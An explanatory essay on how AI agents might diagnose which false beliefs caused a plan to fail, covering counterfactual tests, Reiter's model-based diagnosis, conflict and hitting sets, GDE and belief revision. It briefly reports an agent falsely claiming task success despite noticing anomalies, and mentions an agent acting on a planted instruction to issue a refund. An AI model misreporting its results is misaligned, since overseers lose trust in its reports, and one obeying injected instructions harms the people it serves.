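# Can AI agents reliably diagnose which of their own beliefs caused a failure?

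## What does it mean for a belief to cause a failure?

In artificial intelligence, diagnosis is the study of how to find the faulty part of a system that misbehaves. Its classic subjects are electronic circuits, where a fault means a broken component. But an agent that makes plans can fail even when all its components work, because it assumed something false. To learn from the failure, it has to find the false belief among all those it relied on.

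The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. A plan is a course of action that an agent adopts because it expects the actions to achieve a goal. A belief here is anything the agent takes to be true when it plans or acts. This is close to how philosophers use the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case, and a person can believe something without reflecting on it. The entry lists several dispositions that go with believing, including relying on the belief's truth when carrying out plans and being surprised when it proves false. A false belief causes failures through this reliance, and the surprise gives the agent a chance to notice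 the error.

Some beliefs are easier to inspect than others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes beliefs a person is currently thinking about from stored beliefs and from tacit beliefs, which the person has never considered but would accept at once. An artificial agent's beliefs may likewise be stored in a memory file, appear in the text it writes while working, or show only in its actions. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has beliefs in the full sense. For diagnosis, it is enough that the agent acts as though a claim were true and would act differently if it took the claim to be false.

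Beliefs produce expectations, which are predictions about what will happen when the agent acts. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 40 simulated robot tasks with hidden traps, includes a lock that opens counterclockwise. Most agents believe that a key turns clockwise, so they expect a clockwise turn to open the lock, and the key stalls. The stall is a symptom, which *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) defines as any difference between a prediction and an observation, or between two predictions. The failure is that the lock stays shut and the agent misses its goal. Symptoms and failures usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A key that turned more easily than expected would be a symptom without a failure, and a gambler who loses a bet they knew they would probably lose has failed without a symptom.

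De Kleer and Williams also point out that a mismatch between a model and the world can be evidence against either one. An engineer with a dead radio presumes that the circuit diagram is right and the radio is broken. A scientist presumes that nature is in order and the theory needs changing. An agent examining its own beliefs is in the scientist's position. If it fails to open a door, for example, it presumes that the lock works and that one or more of its beliefs are wrong.

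### Language-model agents and their trajectories

A language-model agent's actions come from a large language model, a program trained to continue text. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically (2026)* divides such an agent into the model and a scaffold, the surrounding software that handles prompts, memory and the routing of tool calls. The tools are part of the environment. The agent knows a tool only through the tool's written description and output, so a mistake in the description can give the agent a false belief before it acts.

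The record of a run is its trajectory. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) writes the trajectory after t steps as a list of actions and observations,

τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)),

and has the agent draw its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the task and on τₜ. A fuller record also includes the agent's messages and its written reasoning. Two features of this definition cause trouble for diagnosis. The agent draws its actions at random, so it may act differently when it meets the same situation again. And the list contains no entries for beliefs. Anyone who wants to blame a belief has to infer it from what the agent did and wrote.

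### Detection, diagnosis and repair

Detecting a failure means noticing that something went wrong, diagnosing it means finding the cause, and repairing it means changing something so that the goal can be achieved. Birnbaum, Collins and colleagues observed in 1990 that early research on planning programs that learn from their mistakes often failed to separate diagnosis from repair, because researchers hoped to choose a fix directly from a fairly superficial description of the error. They belonged to a movement that wanted to separate the two by writing down how a plan was meant to work and then asking which of its assumptions had failed.

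Current agents show why the separation matters. In one *LEAF* task, the agent has to put cubes inside a box covered by a transparent lid. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that its gripper kept stalling on the way down, but it concluded that the cube had reached the floor of the box, let go, and reported success with both cubes sitting on the lid. It had noticed an anomaly without recognizing that it had failed. Xie and colleagues restarted failed first attempts at the hardest single-cause tasks with fresh agents and told some of them the hidden cause. That information raised Opus 5.5's recovery rate from 43% to 93%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 29% to 71%. Those increases were most of what the agents gained from being given the fix itself. Both models could carry out the repair but lacked the diagnosis. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached only 61% with the same information, in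 part because it often failed to grasp the object.

An agent can also recover from a failure without diagnosing it. For example, retrying usually fixes a minor execution error such as a missed grasp, which Xie and colleagues call a slip. So recovery does not show that the agent knew what was wrong.

### Harmless errors and bad luck

A false belief may do no harm. For example, a driver may wrongly believe that a bridge is closed but never need to cross it. Similarly, de Kleer and Williams allow for a broken component that gives correct outputs on the current inputs and would fail only on others. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) also note, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, that a trajectory may contain several mistakes that do not all lead to overall failure. Diagnosing a failed run therefore requires showing that a false belief caused the failure, as well as finding the belief.

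Plans can also fail when the agent has reasoned well. Someone who allows an hour for a forty-minute journey but misses the train because of an overturned lorry has had bad luck. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) similarly distinguishes failures caused by an agent's incorrect prior belief from those in which the environment changes or behaves unpredictably. The distinction is useful but not sharp, because a true belief can become false before the agent acts on it. If an agent checks that a road is clear at nine and drives into a new barrier at ten, its outdated belief did cause the failure. The agent should learn to check again before setting off, not to distrust the original source.

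### The counterfactual test

One way to tell which of an agent's false beliefs caused a failure is to ask, for each one, whether the plan would have succeeded if the agent had held the true belief instead, with all else the same. This test adapts the philosopher David Lewis's view that without a cause, at least some of its effects would not have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out his account.

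Let B be the agent's beliefs and W the world, and let S(B, W) be 1 if an agent that plans with B in W reaches its goal and 0 if it does not. Take a false belief b, and let B* be the same set of beliefs with the truth in place of b. Then b caused the failure if

S(B, W) = 0 and S(B*, W) = 1.

"All else the same" means that the world stays as it was, so the lock still opens anticlockwise. The agent also keeps its other beliefs, except those it inferred from b. Its plan and actions must be free to change, because a belief can affect the outcome only through them. The past stays fixed up to the moment the belief is corrected, which is also how Lewis read counterfactuals. We do not ask how the agent might have come to know better, because a different past could have changed other things too.

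Zhang and colleagues apply a similar test to single steps, calling a mistaken step decisive if correcting it would turn the failed run into a success. But steps and beliefs don't match up one to one, since a step can depend on many beliefs and the same false belief can spoil many steps.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli et al., 2026) describes an experiment close to the belief test. The researchers left thirteen copies of an AI coding assistant on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with memory files for notes, and afterwards set them goals such as building the tallest possible tower. One agent that built poor towers had written in its notes that the Place command could not stack blocks reliably and that it should throw them instead. This was false. The researchers erased every mention of it, kept the rest of the memory, and compared the edited agent with the original over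 five one-hour runs. The edited agent built significantly taller towers. Since both versions used the same model in the same world, this is good evidence that the belief had been holding the agent back, although the researchers, rather than the agent, chose which belief to test.

Deleting a belief differs from correcting it, as another of their edits shows. One agent had correctly discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the island's highest point. But it did better at piling as many objects there as possible, probably because it went back to placing them, which is slower but more reliable. So a true belief can lower a score, and a test that only deletes beliefs would count that belief as a fault.

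If an agent fails once with a false belief and succeeds once without it, the second run may just have been lucky. Lewis handled the same problem, for causes that only make their effects more likely, by comparing chances. On his account, e depends on c if the chance of e would have been much lower without c. For a belief, this means comparing how often the agent succeeds with B and with B*. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, does this for steps, changing one step and rerunning the agent from there many times to get a spread of outcomes. Shah also warns against blaming the step where the harm becomes visible. When a customer-support agent falls for a planted instruction and issues a refund, the call to the refund tool only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier.

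Even with unlimited reruns, the test can miss beliefs that caused a failure. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that the key turns clockwise and that it has the right key. Correcting either belief alone leaves the door locked, so by the test neither belief caused the failure. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Lewis thought such cases too unclear to decide between theories of causation. If correcting a belief prevents the failure, that is strong evidence that the belief was a cause, but a belief may still have been a cause even if correcting it alone doesn't prevent the failure.

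Often nobody can run the test. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that people who label failed trajectories have no perfect replacement action to insert and no way to regenerate the run from the corrected step, so they have to imagine what would have happened. There may also be no single place to make the correction. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that the causes of a failure can be spread over many steps and lie partly in the model's computation and partly in outside events.

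### What the beliefs are about

Many of the beliefs behind a plan are about the world, such as that the door is unlocked or that the file exists. Others are about tools and actions, such as the belief that Place cannot stack blocks. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) describes agents that call software functions that do not exist or assume a toolkit has capabilities it lacks.

Some of the beliefs that can cause a failure are about the agent itself. Birnbaum and colleagues note that a robot that doesn't know how much it can lift may plan to lift objects that are too heavy for it. Their more interesting example is about chemists, who sometimes put a stopper in a test tube they are heating so that they will hear a pop when it is time to take the tube off the flame. The plan works only if the chemist notices the pop and remembers what it was for. A planner that uses alarms this way relies on beliefs about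 its own attention and memory.

Different false beliefs can produce the same symptom. If a robot's arm fails to raise a crate, the crate may be heavier than the robot thought, the gripper may not hold in the way its manual describes, or the robot may have overestimated its own strength. The remedy depends on which belief was false. If the belief is about the crate, the robot can only revise it. But Birnbaum and colleagues point out that an agent can sometimes make a false belief about itself true by changing how it works. For example, a planner that wrongly assumes it will spot threats in time can start looking for them earlier.

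### Three standards for a reliable diagnosis

An agent's diagnosis of its own failure can be good or bad in three separate ways. It can be correct, meaning that the beliefs it names were false and caused the failure. It can be open about ambiguity, meaning that the agent says so when the evidence fits several answers. Such ambiguity is normal. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, states that several competing explanations may fit the same faulty system, and de Kleer and Williams write that the evidence usually leaves more than one possibility. Finally, a diagnosis can be faithful, meaning that it reports what drove the agent's behaviour rather than just a plausible story about it.

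An example with a courier shows how these differ. The courier is an agent with five beliefs. Beliefs a, b and c are that legs A, B and C of the road, respectively, each take 6 minutes. Belief k1 is that route 1 consists of leg A and then leg B, and belief k2 is that route 2 consists of leg B and then leg C, both with no detour or shortcut. The courier drives both routes and promises a customer on route 1 a delivery within 13 minutes.

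| Route | Legs | Beliefs used | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, then B | a, b, k1 | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 2 | B, then C | b, c, k2 | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |

On Route 1, the symptom is that the journey takes three minutes longer than expected, and the failure is that the parcel arrives two minutes after the promised time. Suppose the courier reports that leg A is slower than it thought. The report is correct if leg A really is slow and the courier would have kept its promise had it known. A correct report could still be a lucky guess, given with more confidence than two journey times support. It could also be unfaithful to the courier's reasoning, if the courier never added up any legs and promised 13 minutes because it had promised the previous customer 13 minutes.

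Leg A is the obvious suspect for making route 1 late, because leg B was also part of route 2, which ran on time. That does not rule out leg B, though, because the courier timed only whole routes, and a route can arrive on time even if a belief behind it is false. Which of a, b, c, k1 and k2 was wrong?

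## How does model-based diagnosis find faulty assumptions?

The courier's two journey times leave four minimal explanations: a is false, k1 is false, b and c are both false, or b and k2 are both false. Larger combinations also fit the times, but each contains one of these four. Model-based diagnosis produces such lists systematically, by comparing a model's predictions with observations to find faulty parts or assumptions.

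Researchers first developed model-based diagnosis for electronic circuits, and in 1987 Reiter gave it a general logical form. He contrasted it with diagnosis from experience, which uses rules of thumb such as "when this symptom appears, that part has failed nine times out of ten". Such rules require a history of similar failures. Reiter's approach needs only a description of how the system should work and a record of what it did, so it can in principle diagnose a failure nobody has seen before.

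### Writing the problem down

Reiter's theory takes three inputs. The system description is a set of logical sentences about how the system behaves. The components are a finite list of things that might be at fault. The observations are sentences that record what happened.

The system description uses a predicate written AB, for "abnormal". Each rule about a component applies only if that component is not abnormal. In a circuit, AB(x) means that part x is broken. For the courier, the components are the five beliefs, and AB(a) means that belief a is false. The system description then contains five rules, with times in minutes:

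- if not AB(a), then time(A) = 6
- if not AB(b), then time(B) = 6
- if not AB(c), then time(C) = 6
- if not AB(k1), then time(route 1) = time(A) + time(B)
- if not AB(k2), then time(route 2) = time(B) + time(C)

The observations are time(route 1) = 15 and time(route 2) = 12. If AB(a) is true, the rule for leg A no longer applies, and leg A can take any amount of time. This saves a lot of work because, as de Kleer and Williams point out, the diagnostician has to describe how each part behaves when it works, but not the many ways it might fail.

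Suppose that all five beliefs are true. Then route 1 takes 12 minutes, which contradicts the observed 15. To remove the contradiction, the courier has to stop assuming that some of its beliefs are true. Giving up all five would work, but it would be an overreaction. Reiter therefore adopts a principle of parsimony, by which a diagnosis blames only a minimal set of components. In symbols, a diagnosis is a minimal subset Δ of the components such that

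system description ∪ observations ∪ {AB(x) : x in Δ} ∪ {not AB(x) : x not in Δ}

is consistent, meaning that all these sentences can be true together.

A diagnosis is minimal in the sense that giving up only some of its beliefs leaves a contradiction, so diagnoses can differ in size. {a} is a diagnosis, and so is {b, c}, because giving up b alone or c alone does not restore consistency. The courier's five beliefs have 32 subsets, and giving up all the beliefs in any one of 27 of these subsets restores consistency. Only four of the 27 are minimal, and each of the other 23 adds further beliefs to one of those four.

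### Conflict sets and hitting sets

Checking every subset becomes impractical as the number of beliefs grows. Reiter avoids this by using conflict sets, an idea he took from de Kleer's earlier work on circuits. A conflict set is a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, given the system description and the observations. For the courier, beliefs a, b and k1 together imply that route 1 takes 12 minutes, but it took 15, so {a, b, k1} is a conflict set.

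Another conflict set is harder to see because route 2 ran on time. If a and k1 are true, leg B took 15 − 6 = 9 minutes. If c and k2 are true, it took 12 − 6 = 6 minutes. So {a, k1, c, k2} is also a conflict set, provided that leg B takes equally long on both journeys. De Kleer and Williams noticed the same thing in their circuits, where a measurement can match one prediction and contradict another. The 12 minutes on route 2 match what b, c and k2 imply, but they could also result from two errors that cancel out.

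A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set. Reiter's central theorem is that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets. Beliefs a and k1 belong to both of the courier's conflict sets, so each is a diagnosis by itself. Belief b belongs only to {a, b, k1}, so a diagnosis containing b must also include a belief from the other set, {a, k1, c, k2}. Including a or k1 would make b redundant, so the remaining diagnoses are {b, c} and {b, k2}.

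| Diagnosis | What would explain the times |
|---|---|
| {a} | Leg A takes 9 minutes |
| {k1} | Route 1 has a three-minute detour |
| {b, c} | Leg B takes 9 minutes and leg C takes 3 |
| {b, k2} | Leg B takes 9 minutes and route 2 has a three-minute shortcut |

So leg B remains a suspect, but b cannot be the only false belief.

To prove the theorem, suppose the courier gives up a set of beliefs Δ and keeps the rest. If Δ contains no member of some conflict set, the courier keeps that whole conflict set, and its beliefs still contradict the observations. If Δ contains a member of every conflict set, the remaining beliefs cannot form a conflict set, so they are consistent with the observations. Giving up Δ therefore restores consistency exactly when Δ is a hitting set, and the minimal sets that restore consistency are the minimal hitting sets. (Reiter also has to show that, for a minimal set,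 it makes no difference whether one declares its members abnormal or merely stops assuming that they are normal.) Δ only needs to contain a member of each minimal conflict set, since every larger conflict set contains a minimal one.

The courier's problem has the same structure as a circuit that de Kleer and Williams analyse. The circuit has three multipliers, which should each output 6, and two adders. Each adder sums two of the multipliers' outputs, and the middle multiplier feeds both adders. One adder outputs 10 instead of 12, while the other correctly outputs 12. If the legs stand for multipliers and the routes for adders, the conflict sets and diagnoses of the two problems match one for one.

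Earlier diagnostic programs mostly assumed that only one thing had gone wrong. This makes the method very simple, because the faulty assumption must then belong to every conflict set. For the courier, this leaves a and k1 as candidates. But if leg B had become slower and leg C faster, such a program would have identified a true belief as false.

A diagnosis in Reiter's sense is a set of beliefs whose falsity would account for the observations, but an agent still has to work out which of them caused the failure. Take the diagnosis {b, c}, and suppose leg B takes 9 minutes and leg C takes 3. Both beliefs are then false, but by the counterfactual test only b caused the courier to promise too early a delivery on route 1. Correcting b would have led the courier to expect 15 minutes and promise accordingly, while correcting c would have changed nothing on that route. Belief c is in the diagnosis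 because its error hid the slowness of leg B on route 2.

### Growing a hitting-set tree

To compute the diagnoses, Reiter uses a theorem prover, which is a program that draws logical conclusions. Given a set of assumptions, the prover either finds a contradiction with the observations and returns a conflict set, or reports that there is none. Each call to the prover may be expensive, so Reiter organizes the calls in a tree that avoids unnecessary ones. On the courier's problem it grows like this:

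1. The prover tests all five beliefs together and returns {a, b, k1}. This set labels the root of the tree, and one branch grows for each member.
2. On branch a, the prover tests the four beliefs other than a and finds no contradiction. So {a} is a diagnosis. The same happens on branch k1.
3. On branch b, the prover tests the beliefs other than b and returns {a, k1, c, k2}. Four new branches grow, for {b, a}, {b, k1}, {b, c} and {b, k2}.
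4. The program closes {b, a} and {b, k1} without calling the prover, because they contain the diagnoses {a} and {k1} and so cannot be minimal. The prover finds no contradiction on the other two branches, and {b, c} and {b, k2} are diagnoses.

The program has made six calls. The tree grows level by level, so it yields diagnoses with one member first, then those with two, and so on. A user who thinks a triple fault is too unlikely to check for can stop after the second level.

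The tree also needs a rule for conflict sets that are larger than necessary. For example, a prover might return {a, b, c, k1} even though c plays no part in the contradiction. If Reiter's program later finds a smaller conflict set within this one, it removes the branch for the unnecessary member and everything below it.

This rule contained a mistake. In *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson gave an example in which it loses a diagnosis. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the courier's beliefs, the conflict sets are {p, q}, {q, r}, {p, r}, {q, s} and {q}. Every hitting set must contain q, because of {q}, and also p or r, because of {p, r}, so the correct diagnoses are {p, q} and {q, r}. The tree has the conflict set {p, q} at its root and can reach the diagnosis {p, q} by two paths, p then q or q then p. The program keeps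 the copy on branch p and closes the other as a duplicate. It then finds the conflict set {q}, which shows that p was unnecessary at the root, and cuts branch p, which removes the only remaining copy of the diagnosis {p, q}.

The corrected version lets both paths lead to a single shared node, which turns the tree into a directed acyclic graph. Cutting one path then leaves the node attached to the other. Greiner and colleagues proved that this version finds every minimal hitting set, whereas Reiter had stated his result about pruning without a proof. The error can arise only when the prover returns conflict sets that are not minimal, but it is serious. In the example, the program would present {q, r} as the only explanation when there are two.

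### How the General Diagnostic Engine keeps track

De Kleer and Williams independently arrived at the same characterization of diagnoses in the same year and built a program around it, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE). They call a hypothesis about what is wrong a "candidate", and their minimal candidates are Reiter's diagnoses. GDE keeps a list of minimal candidates and updates it whenever a new conflict set arrives.

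For the courier, the list starts with the empty set, the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. When the conflict set {a, b, k1} arrives, the empty set no longer explains everything, so GDE replaces it with {a}, {b} and {k1}. When {a, k1, c, k2} arrives, {a} and {k1} stay on the list because each contains one of its members. {b} does not, so GDE extends it with each member of the new conflict set, giving {a, b}, {b, k1}, {b, c} and {b, k2}. It then drops {a, b}, which contains all of {a}, and {b, k1}, which contains all of {k1}, because {a} and {k1} are already on the list.

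The list went from three candidates to four as more evidence came in. A candidate that GDE has eliminated never returns, but larger ones can take its place. Suppose the courier now times leg B by itself. If the leg takes 6 minutes, only {a} and {k1} survive. If it takes 9, only {b, c} and {b, k2} do. If it takes 7, none of the four fits, and GDE replaces them with {a, b, c}, {a, b, k2}, {b, c, k1} and {b, k1, k2}. Reiter works through the corresponding measurement on the multiplier circuit. So an agent cannot treat its first list of explanations as final and simply cross them off one by one. In the 7-minute case it does learn something for certain, since b belongs to every remaining candidate and must be false. (GDE also uses the probabilities of faults to decide what to measure next.)

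GDE finds its conflict sets by recording, for every prediction, the minimal sets of assumptions that imply it. After both journeys, the courier's record would look like this:

| Leg | Predicted minutes | Sets of beliefs that imply this |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | {a} |
| A | 9 | {b, k1} or {c, k1, k2} |
| B | 6 | {b} or {c, k2} |
| B | 9 | {a, k1} |
| C | 6 | {c} or {b, k2} |
| C | 3 | {a, k1, k2} |

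Two different times for the same leg cannot both be right, so combining any set of assumptions that implies one with any set that implies the other produces a conflict set. For leg B, {b} and {a, k1} combine into {a, b, k1}. Similarly, {c, k2} and {a, k1} combine into {a, k1, c, k2}. A record of which beliefs support which expectations is called a justification structure. GDE keeps this record with an assumption-based truth maintenance system, a program that stores each inference so that GDE never has to repeat it. GDE works through smaller sets of assumptions first, so that the conflict sets it finds are minimal.

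The record may be incomplete, because the program that makes the predictions may miss some inferences. De Kleer and Williams show that GDE will then find fewer conflict sets and fail to eliminate some candidates, but will not eliminate one by mistake. A courier who never noticed the contradiction involving route 2 would still wrongly suspect b alone, but would not have cleared any assumption that might be false.

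Conflict sets can also be too large, and Stern, Kalech and colleagues warn in *Exploring the Duality in Conflict-Directed Model-Based Diagnosis* that a hitting set of such conflicts may not be a diagnosis. If the courier had {a, b, c, k1} instead of {a, b, k1}, c would be in both conflict sets and would seem to be a sufficient explanation. But giving up c leaves a, b and k1, which still contradict the 15 minutes. A program with doubtful conflict sets therefore has to test each candidate against the observations before accepting it, as Reiter's tree does.

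Stern and colleagues also found that the theorem works in reverse, so the minimal conflict sets are the minimal hitting sets of the diagnoses. In the courier's case, a set that hits {a}, {k1}, {b, c} and {b, k2} must contain a and k1, plus either b or both c and k2, so the minimal ones are the same two conflict sets as before. Their program uses this symmetry to alternate between searching for conflict sets and searching for diagnoses, with the results of each search guiding the other.

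### How hard is it?

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible sets to blame, which is 32 for the courier's five beliefs and more than a million for twenty. Searching the smallest sets first does not help much. Stern and colleagues consider a system with 1,000 components in which the smallest diagnosis has five members. The search would have to rule out every set of four, about 41 billion in all, before reaching it.

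Conflict sets avoid most of this work, but diagnosis can still be hard. Stern and colleagues point out that the approach's two problems, finding the minimal conflict sets and finding their minimal hitting sets, are both NP-hard, so no known method solves either one quickly in every case. For a logic as expressive as first-order logic, even a slow method can't always work, because no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary set of sentences is consistent. This is why Reiter puts the word "algorithm" in quotation marks. The courier's problem avoids this difficulty because it only involves solving a few linear equations.

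The difficulty of diagnosis also depends on whether the agent wants one explanation or needs to know if there are others. Mozetič (1994), in *Computing Minimal Diagnoses with Critical Set Algorithms*, explains that a program can find one minimal diagnosis quickly if its model consists of simple rules about normal behaviour. It can start by giving up every belief, then restore them one at a time, leaving out any that causes a contradiction. If the courier restores a, b and c first, it has to leave out k1 and concludes that route 1 has a detour. If it restores a last, it concludes that leg A is slow. Both diagnoses are valid, and which one the courier finds depends on the order in which it restores its beliefs. But according to Mozetič, finding the next diagnosis is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in the class NP. An agent that stops at its first diagnosis will not know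 whether others also fit the evidence.

An agent may also know something about how its beliefs tend to go wrong. Suppose the courier knows that whenever it is mistaken about a leg, the leg is slower than it thought. That rules out {b, c}, which requires leg C to take only 3 minutes. Such knowledge narrows the possibilities, but Mozetič notes that it can make finding even the first diagnosis NP-complete. Hipler, Leucker and Rodler (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA*, point out that the minimal diagnoses represent all the others only if the model describes nothing but normal behaviour. In that case, adding suspects to a diagnosis always gives another set that fits. With the courier's extra knowledge, however, {a} still fits the times but {a, c} does not, because b and k2 imply that leg C took exactly 6 minutes, which is no slower than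 expected.

Once a program has all the minimal conflict sets, it can list their minimal hitting sets, a problem mathematicians have studied for its own sake. *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman--Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* (2026) gives the best known running time for an equivalent problem as N^(O(log N / log log N)), where N is the size of the input. This grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. *Enumeration of minimal transversals of hypergraphs of bounded VC-dimension* (Mary, 2024) describes the existence of a polynomial method as a long-standing open question. In 2026, Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa ruled out such a method on the assumption that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is, roughly, that a basic problem of logic takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. OpenAI has since announced that its models disproved it,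 and independent researchers were examining the result when Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) appeared. If the disproof is correct, the question of a polynomial method is open again.

Worst cases can be misleading, however. De Kleer and Williams found that one, two or three faults usually suffice to explain a symptom, so in practice GDE's computation tends to grow with the square or cube of the number of possible faults. Mozetič tested diagnostic programs on an adding circuit with 5,000 components and on a model of the heart with 3,096 different electrocardiogram patterns. For the heart model, a simple method that removes one suspect at a time needed 28,298 calls to the model. Two more sophisticated methods with better worst-case guarantees needed 33,613 and 45,962. On both systems, calls to the model took up most of the running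 time, and Mozetič concluded that making each call faster was more promising than reducing the number of calls. For an agent, the equivalent of a call to the model is checking whether a given set of beliefs fits what happened.

### From broken parts to false beliefs

The theory doesn't require the components to be physical. De Kleer and Williams apply their term "constituent" to processes and even to the steps of a logical inference. They write that the assumption in doubt could be a scientific hypothesis or a commonsense one, such as the expectation that things stay as they were.

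An agent that diagnoses its own beliefs is doing theory formation, like the scientist with the doubtful theory, whereas the engineer with the dead radio is troubleshooting. If multiplier M1 is abnormal, it deviates from its design, and replacing it solves the problem without changing the design. If belief a is abnormal, there is no physical part to replace, so the agent has to change its model and every other plan that relies on leg A taking 6 minutes.

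The two tasks also differ in what the diagnostician can take for granted. Someone troubleshooting a circuit can usually trust the circuit diagram and put it in the system description, which is assumed to be true. An agent has no such diagram, so its system description consists of more of its own beliefs. It has to decide which beliefs to treat as possibly false. Suppose the courier had been so sure of its map that it included k1 and k2 in the system description. Its conflict sets would have been {a, b} and {a, c}, and its diagnoses {a} and {b, c}. If the real cause was a detour on route 1, neither diagnosis would have been correct. If the courier had also included a and b, there would have been no diagnosis, because a diagnosis exists only if the system description is consistent with the observations.

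The method also treats observations as true unless the agent represents them as open to doubt. The courier, for example, might have misread its watch. To allow for that, it could add a belief w, that the watch is reliable, and a rule that if w is true, the journeys took as long as the watch showed. Every conflict set would then include w, and {w} would be a fifth diagnosis. But the courier has to think of w first. Reiter acknowledges that his theory needs a list, fixed in advance, of the components that might fail. He gives the example of bridge faults, unintended connections between parts of a circuit, which Randall Davis could analyse but which fall outside Reiter's theory. For an agent, the equivalent is an assumption it never knew it was making.

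### The link to belief revision

Philosophers and computer scientists study a closely related problem called belief revision, which is how an agent should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them. The most influential answer is the AGM framework, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. According to *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), the framework requires the agent to accept the new information, remain consistent, and otherwise change its beliefs as little as possible.

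*Local Diagnosis* (Wassermann, 2000) describes a method of belief revision that is almost the same as Reiter's method of diagnosis. The agent adds the new information to its beliefs and finds every minimal inconsistent subset of the result, which Wassermann calls a kernel. It then gives up at least one member of each kernel. One of the courier's kernels contains the observation that route 1 took 15 minutes, the rules for leg A, leg B and route 1, and the assumptions that a, b and k1 are true. Removing the observation and the rules leaves the conflict set {a, b, k1}. Giving up a member of each kernel corresponds to choosing a hitting set.

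Belief revision corresponds only loosely to Reiter's diagnosis. In general, it lets the agent give up more than necessary, and give up anything in a kernel, including a rule or the new observation itself. Wassermann recovers Reiter's diagnoses by requiring the agent to give up no more than necessary, and to give up the assumptions being tested before anything else.

Wassermann also uses the link to reduce the number of beliefs an agent has to check, since an agent with thousands of beliefs should not have to check all of them when one delivery is late. Her program starts from the quantities in the observation and follows their connections to find the assumptions that might be relevant. In a circuit with eleven components, this narrowed the search to three, one of which turned out to be irrelevant.

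The two fields differ most in what they produce. Diagnosis gives the courier a list of four possibilities, while revision must give it one new set of beliefs. The AGM framework assumes that some beliefs are more entrenched than others, and the agent chooses by giving up the less entrenched ones first. Almeida and Casals note that the framework offers limited guidance on where this ordering should come from.

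## How has model-based diagnosis been applied to agents' plans and beliefs?

Unlike the courier, a real planner does not come with a list of its beliefs, so anyone diagnosing its failures must first decide which beliefs to include. The obvious candidates are beliefs about the world, such as how long a road takes to drive. Birnbaum and colleagues also included beliefs about the planner itself.

### A chess program with a model of its own planning

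They gave a chess program a description of how it made its decisions. According to the description, the program has a rule for recognizing each kind of threat, and on every turn it looks for captures the opponent could make on the next move. It plans a reply to each threat it finds, gives the plan a priority and a deadline, and queues it. It then carries out the queued plan with the highest priority.

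From this description, the program derives expectations about its own play, and it records each derivation as a justification structure. If the opponent threatens its knight, the record looks roughly like this:

- The program will save the knight, because
  - moving the knight will block the threat,
  - the program will make that move, because
    - the move is in the queue, and
    - nothing in the queue has a higher priority, and
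  - the program will move before the opponent takes the knight.

When an expectation fails, the program works backwards through the record using two rules. If the expectation needed all of its supports, at least one of them is at fault. If any one of them would have been enough, they are all at fault. Both rules agree with the theory of conflict sets. Suppose an expectation has supports p and q. If it needed both, its failure yields the conflict set {p, q}. If either would have been enough, its failure yields two conflict sets, {p} and {q}, so every hitting set contains both p and q.

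The first rule leaves the program with several suspects. The program then rules out any support that it observed to be true during the game. For example, if it saw the knight's move in its queue, it can look at the priorities instead. This is stronger evidence than the courier had about leg B, because the program observed the support itself and not just a result that depends on it.

The main example is a fork, in which a black pawn attacks the program's rook and knight at once. No move protects both, so the program saves the rook, which is worth more, and loses the knight. This violates its expectation that it will block every threat. It had a good reply to the threat against the knight, but it had also assumed that it would get a chance to make that reply.

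Assumptions of this form are awkward to diagnose. "There will be a time when I can move the knight" is true if even one suitable moment exists, so it has as many possible supports as there are moments. By the second rule, the program would have to explain why every one of infinitely many moments was unsuitable. Birnbaum and colleagues avoid this by grouping the moments according to what was wrong with them:

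- At first, the knight's move was not yet in the queue.
- Once it was in the queue, saving the rook had a higher priority.
- After that, it was too late, because the opponent had taken the knight.

Since one suitable moment would have been enough, the program only has to find one group that it can do something about. It could queue the knight's move earlier, give the knight priority over the rook, or delay the capture, perhaps by putting the opponent in check. Only the first option works in this position. To queue the move earlier, the program must form the goal of saving the knight earlier, which requires detecting the threat earlier. The program therefore infers on its own that it should cope with forks by detecting them earlier.

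After each step of the diagnosis, the program checks whether it has enough information to make a repair, and stops as soon as it does. This saves effort, but the first thing it finds that it can change may not be the belief that was most seriously wrong. In a position where it could have delayed the capture by giving check, it might have stopped at that fix and never detected that its warnings come too late. It also does not search for other explanations that fit, so it cannot report that its diagnosis is ambiguous.

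### An experiment to separate two suspects

Sometimes the program can test the beliefs that might have caused a failure. Collins, Birnbaum and colleagues, in *Plan Debugging in an Intentional System*, describe how it learned about discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. To save time, the program does not search the whole board on every turn. Focus rules direct it to where new threats are likely to be, which at first is only the piece that has just moved. In the example, the opponent advances a pawn, opening a line from its bishop to the program's rook. The program doesn't detect the threat, takes the pawn with its knight, and loses the rook.

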